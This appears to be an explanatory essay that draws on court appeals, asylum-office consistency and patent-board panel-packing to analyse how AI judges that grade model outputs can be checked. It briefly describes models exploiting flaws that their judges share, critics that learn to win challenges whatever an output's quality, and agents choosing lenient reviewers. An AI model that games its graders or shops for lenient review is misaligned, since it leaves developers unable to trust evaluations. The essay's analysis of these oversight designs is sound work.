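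Adding more language models with the same weakness to the pool would not lower the reward for the flaw. A verifier that runs the code could lower it, but only for faults that its tests can detect. The developer could not spot the problem from the pool's acceptance rates, because they would rise whether the model was learning the flaw or improving its answers. To tell the difference, the developer needs a check from outside the pool, by a person or a judge that does not make the same mistake.

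## What does an appeal correct?

Random assignment stops a party from choosing its judge, but it does not correct a judge's wrong decision. Courts rely mostly on appeals for that. A higher court reviews a decision only when someone asks it to, and that is nearly always the party that lost.

### Why courts let the loser decide

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why this arrangement can correct errors with few resources. The loser has followed the whole case and often knows whether the judge made a mistake. The higher court knows nothing about the case before reviewing it. If losers appeal mistaken decisions and accept correct ones, the higher court can spend its time on the mistaken ones.

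The cost of appealing separates the two groups. A loser appeals if

q × g > c,

where q is the chance of reversal, g is what the loser would gain from it, and c is the cost of the appeal. Suppose $200,000 is at stake, and the higher court reverses 70 percent of wrong decisions and 20 percent of right ones. Appealing a wrong decision is then worth $140,000 on average, and appealing a right one is worth $40,000. If an appeal costs $80,000, only the victims of a mistake will pay for one. If it costs $20,000, both groups appeal, and the court could restore the separation with a $60,000 filing fee. If it costs $160,000, nobody appeals without a subsidy.

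Appeals let a legal system concentrate spending on the cases where a mistake is likely, rather than spend more on every trial. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, 100 appeals at $100,000 each cost $10 million, the same as spending an extra $10,000 on every trial.

If only victims of a mistake appeal, the higher court could reverse every decision it sees without examining the case. Losers with no real complaint would then start appealing too. The sorting therefore lasts only if appeals judges examine each case and don't treat the appeal itself as evidence of a mistake.

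Real appeals are less well sorted than in the model. Americans file hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and about three-quarters fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). Some losing litigants misjudge their chances, while others have so much at stake that a slim chance is worth the cost. Intel faced verdicts of about $2.2 billion, so a 2 percent chance of reversal would have been worth $44 million.

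### What never reaches an appeals court

Most patent cases settle, so they never produce a final judgment to appeal. By the time they settle, a fast schedule or a refusal to dismiss a weak claim early has already raised the settlement price. Gugliuzza and Anderson point out that judges who compete for cases have relied heavily on rulings that are hard to appeal, such as denying a motion to dismiss or postponing a decision.

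Transfer rulings became an exception because the Federal Circuit reviewed them by mandamus while the case was still pending. Gugliuzza and Anderson list 44 of its decisions on Alan Albright's transfer rulings through 2022. The court granted 21 petitions in full and two in part, and denied the other 21. That is a high success rate for a remedy that normally requires a clear abuse of discretion. In a separate order, the court criticized Albright's "egregious delay" in handling a transfer request.

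The orders seem to have changed how Albright ruled. Between September 24 and November 15, 2021, the Federal Circuit granted 12 of 14 petitions. In 2022 it granted only three of ten, one of them only in part. Gugliuzza and Anderson report that Albright had become much more likely to transfer cases, which would have left fewer bad refusals to challenge. Companies may also have brought weaker petitions. This change in his rulings probably mattered more than the orders themselves, since Waco received more than 2,000 patent cases in Albright's first three years.

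Overturning a verdict from an AI judge with fixed parameters corrects only that verdict, unless the developer uses the reversal to revise the judge.

Appeals courts also correct less when they are busy. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) studied a surge in immigration cases that began in 2002, when the Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. Appeals from its immigration board go straight to the federal appeals courts, and most of these went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. The two courts' caseloads rose by more than 40 percent, while those of the other circuits changed little.

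Huang then looked at civil appeals, which had nothing to do with immigration. The two flooded courts began to reverse trial judges less often, while reversal rates in the other circuits stayed level. Something similar had happened in the Second Circuit in 1998, when five of its thirteen seats were empty. Reversals fell during that shortage and recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats. Democratic appointees' share of the court grew both when judges left and when new ones joined, so a political shift would not explain why reversals fell and then rose.

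The data cannot show whether the lighter review was better or worse, or whether judges, clerks or staff lawyers caused the change. The official standards of review had stayed the same, so two circuits can cite the same standard but apply it with different strictness, which Huang calls a "silent split." Litigants apparently didn't notice, because the number of civil appeals didn't change suddenly. Since crowding in trial courts can increase reversals, a reversal rate alone is weak evidence of how many decisions were wrong.

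People who review an AI judge's doubtful verdicts could come under the same pressure, because the quickest way to clear a long queue is to agree with the first judge. A developer could make that harder by hiding the first verdict until the reviewer has reached one independently. Nobody has tested whether Huang's result applies to these reviewers, but the result is a good reason to add reviewers when escalations increase.

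### Nobody appeals a wrong acceptance

A lawsuit has a loser whichever way the judge rules. An AI output usually has only a producer, meaning the model that wrote it or the developer behind that model, and the producer loses only when the judge says no. Suppose an AI judge evaluates 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 855 | 45 |
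| Bad outputs | 20 | 80 |

The producer has a reason to appeal the 45 good outputs that the judge rejected. Nobody appeals the 20 bad ones that it accepted, although those errors usually do the most harm.

Letting the producer appeal can even make this worse. An AI system can file an appeal with almost no effort, so the producer may as well appeal all 125 rejections. If the reviewer decides 90 percent of them correctly, it reinstates about 40 good outputs and 8 bad ones. Total errors fall from 65 to about 33, so a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would consider the appeal a success, but false acceptances rise from 20 to 28.

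Some legal procedures have the same gap. American prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a mistaken one stands. At the Patent Office, an applicant can appeal a rejection, but no one appeals when an examiner grants a bad patent, because the applicant is satisfied and no one else is a party. Congress has partly addressed this by letting outsiders ask the office to reconsider granted patents. Companies accused of infringing a patent have the strongest reason to ask, because they could be held liable if it remains in force.

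The simplest substitute for a missing appellant is a random recheck. If the developer rechecks 5 percent of the 875 accepted outputs, or about 44, it should expect to find one of the 20 bad ones, with a 36 percent chance of finding none. Random rechecks are much better at measuring the problem than at removing it. After 20 such batches, the developer would have rechecked about 875 outputs and found about 20 bad ones, enough to estimate that roughly 1.4 to 3.5 percent of accepted outputs are bad.

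Rechecks can discourage bad outputs if failing one carries a penalty. Suppose an accepted output earns a reward of 1 in training, 5 percent of accepted outputs are rechecked, and a bad output caught by a recheck loses X instead. On average, a bad output that fools the judge then earns 0.95 − 0.05X, which falls to zero when X is 19. A penalty that large would make training erratic, and it would severely punish a good output whenever the recheck was wrong. Rechecking 20 percent, the rate in the Gujarat pollution audits, would lower the break-even penalty to 4.

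### Looking where the errors are

A targeted audit finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose the developer knows that the judge does badly on code without tests. If 100 of the accepted outputs are code without tests, and 12 of the 20 bad outputs are among them, rechecking 44 of those 100 would find about five bad outputs, compared with one for the random recheck.

This approach never examines the other eight. It also works less well if the producer learns what attracts an audit, or if training shifts errors into the outputs that nobody checks. The developer could recheck 34 outputs from the suspect group and 10 from the rest. Those 10 will rarely include an error in any one batch, but over several months they would show whether errors have begun to appear outside the suspect group.

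The developer could also create an opponent by rewarding a second model, a critic, for successfully challenging accepted outputs before a reviewer. Under Shavell's condition, the size of the reward matters less than how it compares with the cost of a challenge. Suppose the reviewer upholds 80 percent of challenges to bad outputs and, by mistake, 10 percent of challenges to good ones. If challenges are free, the critic gains by challenging all 875 accepted outputs. The reviewer would then remove 16 bad outputs and about 86 good ones.

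Now suppose a successful challenge earns 1 point and every challenge costs 0.3. If b is the chance that an output is bad, the challenge succeeds with probability

0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.7b.

This exceeds 0.3 only if b is above about 29 percent, so the critic has to be selective. If 40 outputs meet that test and 15 are bad, the reviewer removes 12 of the bad ones and two or three good ones.

The critic needs information that the first judge lacked, for example from running the code or checking the cited sources. Otherwise its challenges are guesses, like those of a litigant who did not attend the trial. Training could also teach the critic to make challenges that the reviewer tends to uphold, whether or not the output is bad, just as models learned to exploit fixed judges in the judge-hacking experiments. The developer would therefore also have to check a sample of upheld challenges.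 The numbers here illustrate the incentive and do not come from a test of such a system.

### Escalating when the judge is unsure

Many AI systems have no appellant, so they trigger a review when the judge's confidence is low. Courts have a comparable filter called discretionary review, in which a higher court looks briefly at a case before deciding whether to hear the appeal. The US Supreme Court chooses its cases this way. Shavell proposes also offering discretionary review at the first level of appeal, as an option alongside a full appeal.

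In Shavell's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a brief review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The brief review sorts cases into weak ones, with a 10 percent chance of reversal, and strong ones, with a 90 percent chance. If a loser starts with a 25 percent chance, the expected benefit of a full appeal is only $62,500, which is less than its cost. But the brief review has an 18.75 percent chance of finding a strong case, and hearing a strong case has an expected benefit of $225,000, or $125,000 after subtracting the cost of the full appeal. The expected gain from the review is therefore about $23,400, slightly more than the review costs.

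With these figures, it is best to stop if the chance of reversal is below about 23 percent, start with a brief review if it is between 23 and 69 percent, and go straight to a full appeal if it is higher. An AI developer could set similar thresholds for using a cheap second check or an expensive expert. In court, the first estimate of the chance of reversal comes from a litigant who thinks the judge was wrong, but an AI system often has to rely on the judge that may have made the mistake.

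In the running example, suppose the judge is unsure about 90 of its 875 acceptances, including 8 of the 20 bad ones. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad outputs would find about 7 of those 8. The other 12 bad acceptances go through without review because the judge was confident about them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes Trust-or-Escalate (Jung et al., 2025) as using one model's confidence to decide when to send a case to a human, with provable guarantees. A guarantee is valuable because a model's stated confidence can be badly off. But a guarantee about the average quality of the verdicts a judge keeps still allows some wrong verdicts, all of which the judge was confident about. Confidence thresholds set on past cases may also fail after training changes the outputs.

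Zhu and colleagues compared their own method with others, including this kind of escalation. The cascade they tested ranks the judges by overall quality and calls the next one only when it is uncertain. Risk is again the average squared error of the system's estimate that an output is good. A call to a language-model judge costs 1 and a call to a verifier costs 0.1.

| Task | Risk, best single judge | Risk, cascade | Cost, cascade | Risk, general panel plus specialists | Cost, panel |
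|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard GSM8K: valid reasoning? | 0.235 | 0.218 | 2.76 | 0.214 | 2.90 |
| MATH-500: correct answer? | 0.073 | 0.066 | 1.67 | 0.068 | 1.70 |
| LLMBar: which answer follows the instruction? | 0.218 | 0.211 | 2.52 | 0.188 | 3.46 |
| JailbreakBench: unsafe response? | 0.118 | 0.121 | 1.43 | 0.109 | 2.29 |
| MBPP: does code that may suit only the public tests really work? | 0.023 | 0.023 | 1.06 | 0.010 | 1.52 |
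| RewardBench: which answer is better? | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1.00 | 0.029 | 1.80 |

Escalation helped on the two mathematical tasks, and on MATH-500 it did slightly better than the panel. On RewardBench the cascade made one call per output, so it never escalated and gained nothing. The MBPP result is more worrying because the cascade did no better than the best single judge, while the panel cut the risk by more than half. Code that passes the visible tests can look finished even when it is wrong. Escalating when a judge is unsure helps with visibly hard problems, but it gives little protection against plausible errors.

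### Judges that make the same mistakes

Sending every accepted output to a second judge avoids relying on the first judge's confidence. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges make different mistakes.

Suppose the second judge, like the first, accepts 20 percent of bad outputs. If the correlation between their errors on bad outputs is φ, the chance that both accept the same bad output is

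0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8.

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, 4 percent of bad outputs get past both, so the second judge catches 16 of the 20 the first one missed. With a correlation of 0.391, about 10 percent get past both, and the second judge catches only about ten. With a correlation of 0.8, it catches about three, even though its accuracy is the same in all three cases.

Kohli measured such correlations among nine language models from 2024 and 2025, made by seven developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

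The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of "effective" votes with a formula from survey statistics. If every judge's errors have variance v, the average of k judges' errors has variance

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average of n independent judges' errors would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Five judges would already give an n of almost 2.0. A developer could not raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, by adding more similar judges.

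The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on a second set of sentence pairs and by 2.5 points on a set of short reasoning problems. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable labels, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

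All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was correct on 290 of them (90.9 percent). A developer who escalated every disagreement would have sent the other 681 pairs to a reviewer. Those pairs included 251 of the panel's 280 errors, and the remaining 29 would have been missed. Disagreement was therefore a good sign of error in this test, but it was too common for this approach to save much work.

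Some of these shared errors may be reasonable. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human labels were split. Nine models that all preferred the second most common human answer would count as making the same mistake. But the judges also shared a bias, declaring contradictions far too often. A separate test, in which the judges picked the better of two answers, gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

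Using a second judge from a different company does not guarantee different errors. Before choosing a second judge, a developer can measure how correlated its errors are with the first judge's on labeled outputs, and should look especially at the bad outputs that the first judge accepts. A judge that is weaker overall but catches half of those is more useful as a second judge than a stronger one that catches a quarter. For code, a verifier that runs the output may be a better second judge than another language model, because it tests the output's behavior and isn't affected by how convincing the explanation sounds.

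### Who is the last reviewer?

No later review can correct the final reviewer in a chain of appeals, so accuracy matters most at that level. For a mathematical proof, the final reviewer can be a proof checker. When no mechanical check can settle the answer, developers usually assume that an expert or a stronger model is accurate enough.

Choosing the better of two research proposals is a decision of this kind. Suppose the strongest available model agrees with experts on 60 percent of close comparisons, and a human reviewer agrees with them on 77 percent. If the developer had tested the model on only 92 pairs, the 95 percent interval around its score would run from about 50 to 70 percent, so the model might do little better than chance.

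A developer should therefore test a model on the decisions it would review before making it the last reviewer, even if it is strong at other work. In this example the human would be the better last reviewer, but almost a quarter of the final decisions would still differ from the experts' choices. Some of that difference could come from real disagreement about which research is promising, which further appeals would not remove.

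A final reviewer with limited accuracy should decide only some of the cases. Suppose the first judge is right on 65 percent of the cases it finds doubtful and 95 percent of the rest, while the reviewer is right on 77 percent of both. If the reviewer's decision is final, escalating the doubtful cases raises accuracy on them by 12 percentage points, but escalating the rest lowers accuracy on those by 18. For the rest, the reviewer could instead flag disagreements for a closer look, which avoids replacing many correct verdicts with wrong ones.

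People have one advantage as reviewers of AI judges: a small group of them may contribute more independent judgment than a larger group of models, even when each person is no more accurate than each model. On Kohli's three main datasets, human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while the nine models had 2.2 to 2.5.

### Choosing who hears the appeal

An appeal can become an opportunity for forum shopping. Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, lets users of online platforms take moderation disputes to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users can do this if the platform removed their post or if it kept a post they reported. This means someone can appeal a wrong acceptance, which is not the case in most AI systems.

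The user also chooses which body hears the dispute, and the platform has no say. Several bodies may be certified to handle the same kind of dispute. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform normally covers the body's fees even when the platform wins. If three bodies would overturn 30, 50 and 70 percent of the same decisions, a well-informed user picks the one that would overturn 70 percent. A body that wants more cases has a reason to be known for siding with users, just as early domain-name arbitration providers had a reason to please trademark owners.

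The Act contains several safeguards against this. A body's fees may not exceed its costs, and the people who decide disputes may not be paid according to the result. The bodies' decisions also do not bind the platform, so it can refuse to follow one that it considers too lenient, but it can ignore a fair decision just as easily. The rule gives bodies an incentive to favor users, but this is not evidence that any body has acted on it.

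The equivalent in an AI system would be an agent that can choose who reviews its rejected outputs. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reinstated 10 percent of the 80 bad rejected outputs raised false acceptances from 20 to 28. If the agent could choose a reviewer who reinstated 30 percent, false acceptances would rise to 44. Assigning the reviewer at random after the appeal arrives would remove that choice, provided the agent cannot withdraw the appeal and refile it to get a different reviewer.

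## Does consistency review make judges more accurate?

Consistency review compares many decisions to see whether different judges, or one judge at different times, decide similar cases the same way. It can expose problems that an appeal would miss because an appeal examines only one decision. For example, one officer may grant no applications while a colleague in the same office grants two-thirds of them. But because consistency review measures agreement, it can miss errors that judges make consistently.

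### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose 100 cases differ only in strength, and three judges accept the strongest 30, 50 and 70 of them. The judges meet to discuss their differences, and afterward all three accept the strongest 50.

| Cases that deserve to succeed | Wrong decisions by each judge before the meeting | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest 50 | 20, 0 and 20 | 13.3 | 0 |
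| The strongest 70 | 40, 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 |

The meeting removes all the differences among the judges. If 50 cases deserve to succeed, the strict and lenient judges were wrong in opposite directions, so agreeing on the middle corrects both. If 70 do, the judges were too strict by 20 cases on average, and agreeing leaves that bias in place. The one judge who was always right now makes 20 mistakes. The parties benefit because their results no longer depend on which judge they draw, but the decisions are no more accurate.

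Some measures of error would hide this. When 70 cases deserve to succeed, the judges accept 40, 20 and 0 too few. The average squared shortfall is

(40² + 20² + 0²) / 3 ≈ 667 = 20² + 267,

where 20 is the shared bias and 267 is the variance among the judges. The meeting removes the 267, so squared error falls by 40 percent while the number of wrong decisions stays the same.

Judges with the same acceptance rate can still disagree about which cases to accept. Two judges who each accept 50 of the 100 cases may accept the same 50 or entirely different ones, and the only way to find out is to give both judges the same cases.

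### Asylum officers in the same office

US asylum offices assign applications to their officers at random, so large differences in grant rates between officers in one office are mostly scatter. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. To make caseloads comparable, it included only applicants from countries with many claims and a fairly high success rate. It defined an outlier as an officer whose grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below the office's average.

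The share of officers who were outliers ranged from 2 percent in the Region D office to 51 percent in the Region H office. Part of that gap comes from how outliers were defined. Region D granted 62 percent of claims on average, so an outlier there had to grant fewer than 31 percent or more than 93 percent. Region H averaged 26 percent, so an outlier there had to grant fewer than 13 percent or more than 39 percent. But Region E also averaged 26 percent, and only 18 percent of its officers were outliers, so the offices did differ in consistency.

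Among the 52 Region H officers who had decided at least 25 Chinese cases, grant rates ranged from 0 to 68 percent, with an average of 15 percent, and 31 officers were outliers. Luck explains some of this, since an officer who applied the average standard to exactly 25 cases would look like an outlier about a quarter of the time. But luck cannot explain the officer who decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none, because at the office's average rate the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion. Officers who served in different years may have seen different cases, which would explain some of the spread but hardly all of it. The immigration courts had similar gaps. One Miami judge granted 5 percent of Colombian claims, while another in the same building granted 88 percent.

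Every asylum office had a form of consistency review. A supervisor checked each decision, a quality officer regularly checked the supervisors' approvals, and the staff had four hours of training a week. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think these measures could explain why some offices were so consistent. But Region H had the same measures and was still inconsistent, so having a formal review procedure did not guarantee consistency.

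The study measures how much officers' decisions varied. It cannot show which officers were right, because nobody knows how many of the claims were genuine. Region C's officers were consistent about Chinese applicants, with only three outliers among 42. The region granted 72 percent of those applicants' claims. If its applicants resembled Region H's, at least one of the two offices was badly wrong on average. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that differences between applicants could explain a fivefold gap in grant rates.

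A quota would equalize grant rates immediately, but an officer told to grant 15 percent of claims could still grant the wrong ones. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject quotas and recommend better training and more independent appeals. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar whom the Stanford Law Review asked to respond, also cautioned against drastic remedies, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

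### A reviewer with a lenient standard

Checking decisions against a legal standard should catch errors that judges share. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, tried this for nearly 15 years. A team of staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions for legal errors. When they found one, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

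*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tested the program with data on nearly 600,000 cases. Cases were drawn for review at random, which made this a natural experiment, since reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have differed only in the review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the board. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been chief of the office that ran the reviews (Stanford Law School, *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*).

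The board nevertheless reported that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article by two of the researchers, compares the reviewers with the higher court. The reviewers found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

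The same reviews produced the corrections and the published accuracy rate, so every error a reviewer flagged made the board look worse. Ho and colleagues conclude that measuring accuracy this way conflicted with correcting errors. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) argues that the board used the program to reassure Congress with "the appearance of accuracy."

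Some of these features were still in place years later. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's audit agency, describes reviewers who looked only for errors they considered "undebatable." They told the judge about an error only if a majority of the review team and its chief agreed, and the judge could ignore the advice. The board did not track whether judges fixed the errors. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in the newer of the board's two appeal systems, for an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Meanwhile, the court was sending back about 80 percent of the board decisions that veterans appealed.

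Those two figures could both be right. If veterans appealed one decision in ten and the court sent back 80 percent of those, it would have sent back 8 percent of all decisions, the same as the reviewers' error rate. Most of the court's reasons concerned how the board had explained its findings, and a poorly explained decision may still reach the right result. Board officials also objected that reviewing explanations gives the court wide discretion to send cases back. The random comparison is better evidence against the program because these complications affected reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike.

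GAO also recommended studying whether the board's judges decide consistently, but the board disagreed. The board therefore had no check on how much decisions varied from judge to judge, though its accuracy check found few errors.

### Food inspectors who worked in pairs

The best evidence that review can help comes from restaurant inspections in Seattle and the surrounding county. In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) randomly assigned half of the health inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two visited restaurants together, scored the violations separately, then compared results. The department used the disagreements to find the confusing parts of the health code and trained the group on them.

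Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed about major violations in 60 percent of inspections. *Does Peer Review Work?*, the full study, then examined more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups had done alone. Peer review raised the number of violations detected by 17 to 19 percent and made inspectors more consistent. Ho and Elias explain in an essay republished by Stanford Law School that most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations.

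In terms of the opening example, the lenient judges moved toward the strict ones, rather than everyone moving toward the average. That improves accuracy only if the extra violations were real. Many probably were, because the pairs often agreed that a practice was risky and disagreed only about whether to cite it. But the trial had no independent record of each kitchen's violations, so its evidence on consistency is stronger than its evidence on accuracy.

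Peer review may have succeeded because, unlike in the veterans' program, the inspectors discussed specific disagreements soon after seeing the same facts, and finding one didn't lower anyone's public accuracy rate. Inspectors still differed substantially, so the county based each restaurant's rating on its last four routine inspections and compared it only with restaurants in the same ZIP code. The ZIP code comparison helped because the county assigned inspectors mainly by ZIP code. A developer could similarly compare an output's score only with other scores from the same AI judge. This would remove the effect of the judge's general leniency, but it would also hide a real difference in quality if one judge received better outputs than another.

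In the 1960s, federal trial judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn tried something similar, meeting weekly to discuss sentences before imposing them. Judge Theodore Levin of Detroit reported that the meetings affected a third of sentencing decisions. That shows the judges listened to one another, but not whether the changes made the sentences better.

### Adding judges to change the result

The US Patent Office has used consistency as a reason to change who decides a case. Its internal appeals board normally sits in panels of three, chosen by the head of the office. In the dispute behind *In re Alappat*, a panel of three ruled for the inventor. When the examiner asked for reconsideration, the office added five members, including the commissioner who ran it, and they outvoted the original three. In 1994 the Federal Circuit accepted that the commissioner had the power to do this but reversed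 the enlarged panel's decision on the merits.

The practice returned with a newer procedure for challenging granted patents. In the dispute behind *Nidec Motor v. Zhongshan Broad Ocean Motor*, a challenger filed a second petition after the deadline and asked to join it to its own earlier one. Two of the three judges held that the statute didn't allow this. The patent office then added two judges, who sided with the dissenter, and the challenger won three to two.

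The office argued that enlarging panels keeps the board's decisions uniform. Inconsistency was a real problem, because panels of three drawn from a large board will sometimes read the same statute in conflicting ways, and a party's result shouldn't depend on which panel it draws. But when the case reached the Federal Circuit in 2017, two of its judges, Timothy Dyk and Evan Wallach, questioned whether adding judges after an unwelcome decision was the right way to achieve uniformity. The office had been making its decisions more uniform around the enlarged panel's reading of the statute, which the Federal Circuit rejected in 2020 in *Facebook v. Windy City*.

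Who picks the added judges matters most. Suppose 60 percent of a board agrees with the original two-to-one majority. If the office draws two more judges at random, both will side with the dissenter about 16 percent of the time. An official who knows the judges' views can guarantee that result by picking two who agree with the dissenter.

An AI developer could do the same by adding judges to a panel until it accepts an output, or by removing a judge as "inconsistent" because it keeps rejecting outputs. Choosing the panel in advance and keeping it unchanged prevents this. The developer can still settle conflicts between judges with a general rule that applies only to later outputs. The Patent Office equivalent would be a published precedent that binds future panels but doesn't change the outcome of the finished case.

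Researchers can guard against the same problem by registering their methods in advance. Han and Kim registered six judges for their study of how changing the AI judge affects a ranking. After seeing some of the results, they dropped one judge, saying that they had not opened the hosting account it needed. They also changed how a majority vote would count missing verdicts and ties. Because the original plan was registered, readers can see both changes and decide whether they matter.

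### Five judges and nine systems

Han and Kim used 4,000 comparisons from Arena's website, each with one user's vote. The comparisons covered nine systems in 33 of the 36 possible pairings. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google evaluated every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. Han and Kim recorded a win for a system if both verdicts favored it, and a tie otherwise.

They ranked the systems by the users' votes and again by each judge's verdicts. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation,

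τ = 1 − 2d / 36,

where d is the number of system pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Han and Kim also looked at the 23 pairings in which the users had a statistically clear favorite and checked whether each judge clearly favored the same system.

| Judge | Rank correlation with users | Pairs in the opposite order, of 36 | Same verdict in both answer orders | Clear conclusions that match the users' |
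|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median correlation above 0.8, because earlier studies suggested that judges can disagree with people about single answers and still rank systems much as people do. The median was 0.67. Agreement on individual comparisons was low for every judge, with Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

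A judge's consistency was a poor predictor of its agreement with the users. Opus was the least affected by the order of the answers, but its ranking disagreed with the users' on three times as many pairs of systems as Haiku's did.

Developers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. Conclusions from a single judge matched the users' 80 percent of the time on average, and conclusions that two judges shared matched 90 percent of the time. That looks like a general benefit of agreement, but it came entirely from Luna:

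- Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairings. They were right on the same 22 and wrong on the same one, so repeating the test added nothing.
- Luna alone was right on only 7 of its 14 clear conclusions. When it agreed with Haiku or with Flash-Lite, the shared conclusion was right in 7 of 8 cases.
- Pairing Luna with either of the others left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairings, or 35 percent.

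If a developer who already had Haiku had added Luna, most of the conclusions would have disappeared and the share of correct ones would have dropped from 96 to 88 percent. The developer could not have known this without human labels, because agreement between two good judges looks the same as agreement between two judges that share a mistake. The Arena team's results show the same limit for single answers, where even unanimous judges often disagreed with the user.

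The gain depends on one poor judge, so another set of judges could give a different figure. Nine systems are also too few to distinguish systematic errors in a ranking from random ones.

The users' votes record their preferences and may not identify the better answer. Opus and Sonnet, the two larger models, agreed with users less than Haiku did, perhaps because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though Han and Kim did not test that explanation. Their results show which judges predict what Arena's users like. Some developers want to know that, but a developer who cares about correct answers needs a different reference.

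Having only one user's vote per comparison also makes it hard to tell how much bias the judges share. When the three cheaper judges all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user in 15.8 percent of comparisons, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements were independent. Shared bias, which can leave even a large panel with few effective votes, could explain the difference. But so could users sometimes picking the worse answer, because every competent judge would then disagree with them.

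### More verdicts from a biased judge

More data can reduce the noise in a judge's verdicts but not the judge's bias. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the users' preference reliably in 22 of the 23 pairings. In eight of those pairings, it took more than 25 of the users' own votes to show that preference reliably. With up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet still failed to reproduce it reliably in 6 pairings, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16.

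Suppose users prefer system X 55 percent of the time and a biased judge prefers it 48 percent of the time. After 100 verdicts, the judge's 95 percent interval is about 38 to 58 percent, which includes the users' 55 percent. After 10,000, it narrows to about 47 to 49 percent and excludes the users' figure. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that pooling judges of unequal quality can likewise make a ranking "more confidently wrong" as data accumulate.

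Their remedy is to estimate how well each judge distinguishes good systems from bad ones. If the systems' quality scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, judge k prefers system i with probability

1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

When one system scores 1 point higher, a judge with γ = 2 prefers it 88 percent of the time, and one with γ = 0.2 prefers it 55 percent. The method estimates the scores and the γ values together and gives less weight to judges with a low γ. In tests on several public datasets, its rankings were closer to human preferences than those from equal weighting.

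The method is convenient because it needs no correct answers, but this limits what it can detect. Xu and colleagues point out that γ measures how strongly a judge follows the ranking inferred from all the verdicts, not whether the judge is correct. A panel might have four language models that prefer confident but false answers and a fifth judge that checks the facts. If the systems being judged differ mainly in how confidently they write, the method will treat the fact-checker as the unreliable judge. A consistency review that removes outliers would make the same mistake.

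### Giving every judge the same cases

A developer can send the same outputs to every AI judge several times and reverse the order of the answers. No court could retry its cases that way, but Han and Kim collected 60,000 verdicts from AI judges for about $157.

A developer can therefore separate causes of inconsistency that court statistics mix together. If a judge changes its verdict when rerun on the same input, the cause is randomness. If the verdict changes with the order of the answers, the judge is sensitive to position. If each judge is consistent but the judges disagree with one another, the cause is a difference in their standards, and reading the disputed cases may show which instruction they interpret differently.

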